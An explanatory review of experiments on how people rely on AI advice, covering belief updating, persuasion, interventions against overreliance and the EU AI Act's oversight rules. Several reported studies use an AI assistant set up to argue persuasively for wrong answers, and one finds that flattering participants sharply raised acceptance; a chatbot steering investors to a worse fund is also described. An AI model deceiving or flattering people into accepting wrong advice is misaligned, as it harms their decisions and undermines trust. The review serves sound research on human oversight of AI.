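Even with feedback, people often leave their opinion of an AI unchanged. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned each time whether the AI had been right. After 67.3% of the decisions, people gave exactly the same estimate of the AI's accuracy as before. Some of this may be reasonable. The researchers compared people's estimates with a standard formula, which treats an initial expectation as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers:

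expected accuracy = (weight × initial expectation + right answers seen) / (weight + all answers seen)

Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that expectation as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. One right answer should raise her estimate to only 82% (9/11), a change she may not bother to report, while one wrong answer should lower it to 73% (8/11).

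### Low ratings and high acceptance

Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet they adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. This is the opposite of the pattern in the restaurant game, where players who claimed more familiarity reported more trust but followed less advice.

The 61% is compatible with the 21% in Experiment 3 because the fifth question was different. Both groups had learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row. Experiment 1 then ended on the question that each student was least sure of among either her right answers or her wrong ones, while Experiment 3 ended on the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

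People who are unsure also change their minds more readily without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimated how often participants would switch by chance. They assumed that someone who is 21% confident would answer at random in the other 79% of cases, and so would switch about 40% of the time. By the same reasoning, students in Experiment 3 would switch only about 3% of the time. Measured against these estimates, the always-wrong assistant had a similar influence in both experiments. It added about 21 percentage points to the switching rate in Experiment 1 and 18 in Experiment 3, although the second figure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067).

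Accepting an answer from an assistant with such a poor record may also have been reasonable. Under the formula above, someone who at first expected it to be right 80% of the time would still expect 57% after four wrong answers (8/14), and someone who started at 90% would expect 64%. A person who is 21% confident, in the sense just described, has about a 60% chance of being right herself. With the chances this close, a plausible argument could easily persuade her to accept the assistant's answer.

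The low rating is also weaker evidence of a gap than it appears. Students rated the assistant after learning the answer to the fifth question, so those it had just misled again had one more reason to rate it lower. The rating question asked how likely they would be to follow the assistant "in a real situation", and some may have accepted its answers in a quiz but would have refused its advice on something important.

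Experiment 2 provides better evidence that people can notice errors without acting on them. Students who received no feedback still rated the always-wrong assistant as making errors more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 7), but they adopted both assistants' final answers equally often. The primary-care clinicians similarly reported less trust in wrong recommendations but accepted half of them.

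### Conversation and bare answers

About half of the students in Experiment 3 saw only a line claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons or conversation. They adopted the wrong answer to the fifth question 17% of the time, compared with 42% among students who talked to the assistant. The assistant's record had a similar effect in both formats. Students who received feedback accepted an answer given without reasons 25% of the time if the earlier answers had been right and 6% of the time if the earlier answers had been wrong.

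Only the students who had a conversation received reasons, so this comparison does not show that dialogue itself is persuasive. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that single messages shifted opinions about as well as live exchanges. In earlier experiments, written false explanations also increased acceptance without any dialogue, and longer conversations were no more persuasive in Experiment 3. The reasons may therefore have mattered more than the chance to discuss them.

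Conversation also helped students recognise good advice. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, students without feedback adopted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones when the assistant disagreed with them and gave no reasons. After a conversation, they adopted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. Conversation therefore increased overreliance but reduced underreliance much more.

### When true claims had an advantage

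Jones and colleagues tested whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones by combining data from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the assistant's earlier record could not explain the result. When the assistant disagreed with participants, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

People were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, but the gap depended on how confident they had been. In the researchers' model, people who were 50% confident had an 83% chance of giving up a wrong answer and an 82% chance of giving up a right one, a gap of about one percentage point. For people who were 90% confident, the chances were 77% and 60%, a gap of 17 points. Greater confidence reduced the chance of giving up a right answer much more than a wrong one, so people who were confident but mistaken were still fairly easy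 to correct.

Some of the advantage of true claims came from the AI abandoning its position. It did so in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a right one. Without the conversations where it gave up, the overall advantage was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053).

This protection may weaken as models improve. GPT-5 did not give up in any of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the two questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often. In Experiment 4, people adopted GPT-5's final answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

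### Human advisers

Experiment 4 also paired some participants with another person who had the same instructions to persuade them. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. This includes conversations where the adviser supported an answer the participant already held. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the gap was wider, at 83% for the AI and 50% for the human.

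On the fifth question, people adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record made much less difference for human advisers, whose answers people adopted 51% and 45% of the time. Reported trust followed the same pattern. People rated the always-right AI 5.4 for reliability and the half-right one 4.0, compared with 4.3 and 3.8 for human advisers. People's ratings and decisions could therefore move together when they received feedback.

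The human advisers were other online participants, who often did not know the answer. Even when they argued for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI also wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The experiment therefore shows that the AI was more persuasive than unprepared strangers, but it might be much harder for the AI to be more persuasive than a senior colleague.

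### Flattery and effortful thinking

Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuading participants. When the AI's opening message complimented a participant's intelligence or reasoning, the odds that she would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. This estimate adjusts for how she had opened the conversation, including whether she had disagreed. But flattery was not randomly assigned, so the association may partly reflect the AI flattering participants who were already easier to persuade.

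Experiments that varied an assistant's friendliness give mixed results. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a warm style indirectly increased agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) tested how 407 people responded to an assistant that argued against expert recommendations, varying its warmth and whether it tailored messages to their interests. The cues that changed the assistant's persuasiveness did not detectably change how much people relied on it.

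In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. When the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer about four percentage points less often for each standard deviation higher they scored on a scale of this trait. The effect is small, and for this measure it narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of traits tested.

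Unlike the restaurant players who claimed familiarity, participants who said they had studied a subject more were slightly more accurate in it, but they were no harder to persuade. In Yazan's experiment, people who rated their AI literacy higher relied more on the assistant but did not report trusting it more.

### From quiz questions to high-risk decisions

Professionals know more about their work than these students knew about canoes, so they should be harder to mislead on routine cases. But they have the most reason to ask for advice when they are unsure, and unsure participants accepted true and false claims about equally often.

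The first three experiments used psychology students, and none of the four paid people for right answers. People with something to lose may be more careful, but they can still be misled. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones. People who could consult a misleading AI got 17% right, compared with 33% for those who could not.

Two news accounts suggest that people can follow a machine's bad guidance even after seeing it fail or being warned about the motives behind it. According to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, nearly three in five people in a virtual-reality fire followed a robot after watching it get lost and admit mistakes. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two index funds, one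 of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that a bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

The assistant that had always been right and then argued for one wrong answer is the closer comparison to workplace use. A workplace would soon drop an assistant that was always wrong. Students who received feedback accepted the one wrong answer 67% of the time in Experiment 3, where they had been almost certain of the right answer, and 96% of the time in Experiment 1, where they had been unsure. Acceptance may be lower in ordinary work, because this assistant was trying to mislead the students and an accidental error might be easier to spot. Students were also poor at telling deception from error. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong assistant about as likely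 to be mistaken as to be deceiving them on purpose.

Jones and colleagues also told participants not to look anything up, whereas people at work can usually check. But in *The Decision to Verify*, users still relied too much on the chatbot even though they could search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer itself.

Feedback at work is rarely as quick or clear as in these experiments, where participants learned the right answer straight after each conversation. An investor may wait years to find out whether advice was good. Even a doctor who learns the outcome may misjudge the assistant, because a patient may recover after the wrong treatment or get worse after the right one.

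## Attempts to make people follow good advice and reject bad advice

Because feedback at work is often slow or unclear, researchers have tried other ways to improve how people use AI advice. Each attempt is based on an assumption about why people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so its results also test that assumption.

### Making people think first

One common assumption is that people overrely on AI because they don't think about each piece of advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general opinion of an AI's competence and rely on it instead of examining the AI's explanations. To interrupt this habit, they tested three procedures they call cognitive forcing functions. One made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a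 button.

The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and, in each one, had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to replace it with, and explained the replacements. It was right about what to remove in three-quarters of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and suggested removing a different one.

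The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues do not report separate results for correct advice, so the last row is an estimate from their averages.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
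| Right choice when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. The last row suggests that people also rejected slightly more right advice. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small increase would have cancelled most of the gain. Even with forced thinking, people given wrong advice did much worse than people without any AI did on the same meals.

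The study reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the differences were small. On five-point scales, trust in the AI averaged 3.72 with forced thinking and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forced-thinking versions more complex. People who reported more trust followed more wrong advice about what to remove, but not significantly more right advice.

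Later evidence on asking people for a first answer is less encouraging. In the student-records experiment, doing so did not reduce overreliance and seems to have increased it. The 2021 experiment showed no significant differences between its three procedures, but it did not establish that asking for a first answer works on its own.

Differences between the tasks may also explain the conflict. Someone who has already decided to remove the rice can see that the AI has not listed rice among the ingredients. A student's record contains no such clear evidence of an AI mistake. A first answer may therefore help only when it gives people something definite to compare with the advice.

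### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

People may also reject good advice because weighing advice tires them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, released in October 2026, tests this idea with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision but declined to advise the other on two of the first six. The researchers told this second group that the AI deliberately advised only when it would help, but they chose the two decisions at random.

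Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched from their first choice to the AI's recommendation. "Self-rated experts" are the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI that sometimes declined raised acceptance among people who considered themselves expert. Acceptance fell among the others, though this could be due to chance. The two groups responded differently (p = 0.016), but the rise among the self-described experts is less certain by itself, because the published estimates imply a p-value of about 0.07 before adjustment for factors such as initial confidence.

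The experiment cannot show any effect on overreliance, because the AI's advice was always right. It also overstates underreliance. Each decision had two equally good options, and if a participant had already picked one, the AI recommended the other, so refusing to switch was not a mistake. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance still rose when the AI sometimes declined to give advice, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

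Tiredness explains little of the result. Self-rated experts found the task less of a burden when the AI sometimes declined (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64), while the others' ratings did not change. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised the experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points.

Needless contradiction may explain some of the rest, although the researchers tested this in three ways and found no sign that the number of disagreements mattered. On the two decisions where one AI declined, the other told people to choose the alternative good option even if their own choice was already good, which may have annoyed people who were confident in their choices.

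A working system would decline to give advice when it was unsure, which should remove some wrong advice. If experts then accepted the remaining advice more readily, they would also accept more of the errors still in it. This experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

The study also strengthens a finding from the restaurant game, where players who claimed to know the game followed less advice, perhaps because they asked for it less often. In this study, people saw the advice whether or not they wanted it, and self-rated experts still accepted much less of it, even after adjustment for whether their first choice was good. People's ratings of their own expertise, but not their actual accuracy, also predicted how they responded to an AI that sometimes declined to give advice.

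### Separate verdicts on a used car

A single recommendation may hide uncertainty that would help people notice a mistake. For example, an AI that values a used car might judge the price fair based on the photographs but too high based on the mileage and equipment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, released in November 2026, tests whether people make better decisions when they can see such conflicts.

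In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Half also saw two more verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the written specifications. The researchers tested written explanations separately.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.8% | 74.7% |
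| Wrong advice rejected | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Right advice followed, verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected, verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Right advice followed, verdicts disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected, verdicts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement between the AI's two verdicts as confirmation, but they did not treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants could not have known this, and agreement may be a good sign in other systems. But both verdicts came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice.

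For every 100 cars, the separate verdicts led people to follow about 3.7 more right recommendations and 1.5 more wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant. The separate verdicts are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. They would make people less accurate if people responded in the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time.

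### Instructions to be sceptical

The easiest remedy is to tell people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images into two categories, first alone and then, in a second session, with a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. The AI's accuracy was usually 90%, but it fell in steps to 45% during the middle of the second session.

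Before that session, the researchers told everyone that the AI performed well but could make errors. They also told half the participants that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of wrong advice and 85.1% of right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the discussion section more accurately describes no overall change, with a slight tendency to get worse. In an analysis that accounted for how well each person had done alone, the sceptical group benefited a little less from right advice and was not clearly harmed less by wrong advice. The instruction helped in only one of the study's four experiments.

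The instruction may have failed because it did not make people more sceptical. The two groups' ratings of trust and distrust did not clearly differ. The result is therefore better evidence that a single reminder does not help than that scepticism does not help. Peters and Scharlau note that chatbots often come with similar disclaimers, which have had mixed results in research. They cite one study in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

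### Warnings about the AI's errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which warnings had a better chance of working. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified 60 tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all with the same mixture of cells. Most people could do the task almost perfectly alone, so they could reject bad advice if they paid attention.

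In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Their error rates on the ten samples were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. The researchers recommend emphasising the error rate, but the evidence for that wording is weak. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials, and the two wordings did not differ significantly.

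The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the second, with 198 people, the warning cut errors on the ten samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, participants got 32% wrong with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who did the same task without AI got 4% wrong.

People in the third experiment continued to make some of the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. The error rate on the same kind of sample was 24% for people who had not been warned, 15% for those who had and 6% for those who had never used the AI. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly at this stage, so the experiment gives only weak support for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's bias.

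The warnings did not noticeably lead people to reject correct advice. But the task was easy enough that people could answer correctly without the AI. A warning that made people ignore the AI could do more harm in tasks where they need its help.

### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

People may need practice at spotting errors as well as a warning about them. In *To Err Is AI!*, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there, in two batches of ten. An AI classified each review and highlighted the words that had most influenced its classification. Between the batches, some participants completed eight training reviews, in which they corrected misleading highlights and said whether the AI was right, then learned what they had missed.

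The training made people rely less on the AI but did not make their reliance more appropriate. It probably gave them too low an opinion of the AI, which was wrong on half of the training reviews, because the researchers wanted to show its weaknesses, but on only a fifth of the reviews in the two batches. For example, someone might expect the AI to be right 80% of the time before the training, and hold that view as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. By the updating formula from the chat experiments, she should expect only 67% after the training (12/18). She would then reject more of both its right and its wrong advice.

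This suggests that the training should include errors about as often as the real system makes them, or that trainers should say clearly that the examples are unusually bad. The experiment tested neither change.

### Fewer errors or different errors

The table uses d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, to distinguish better judgement from a change in how readily people accept any advice. Each pair of figures shows d′ without the intervention and then with it, roughly estimated from group averages.

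| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced thinking | 64% → 48% | 28% → 33% | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Separate verdicts on cars | 58% → 64% | 30% → 25% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Instruction to be sceptical | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| General warning, second experiment | 30% → 17% | About 1% in both | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| General warning, third experiment | 35% → 32% | About 1% in both | 2.8 → 2.7 |

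The separate verdicts are the clearest case of trading one error for the other, because they reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. The debugging training probably did the opposite, since people relied less on the AI without getting better at choosing when to rely on it. The sceptical instruction hardly changed either error.

Forcing people to think also reduced some overreliance but increased underreliance, though people seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Part of that improvement may come from people who never clicked to see the advice, so it couldn't mislead them. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for a hospital that worries much more about accepting wrong advice than rejecting good advice, even though overall accuracy stays the same.

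### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act tries to limit overreliance partly by making people aware of it. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine and hiring. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it.

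The wording requires providers to make awareness possible. It does not set a share of wrong advice that overseers must catch or mention the opposite error of rejecting right advice. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

None of these experiments shows that awareness alone works reliably. In the third warning experiment, 85% of warned participants and 81% of unwarned ones said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. On average, those participants put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet the warned and unwarned groups both answered incorrectly on about a third of the samples where the AI was wrong, in a task that people could do almost perfectly without it. Participants were free to override the AI, as Article 14 requires, and most knew that it made mistakes, but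 they still often failed to reject them.

However, the warnings were about the AI's errors, while Article 14 is about people's tendency to overrely on AI. Someone may know that a system is sometimes wrong and still believe they would notice its mistakes. A direct test would teach some overseers about automation bias, give all of them the same mix of right and wrong advice, and count how often each group accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice.
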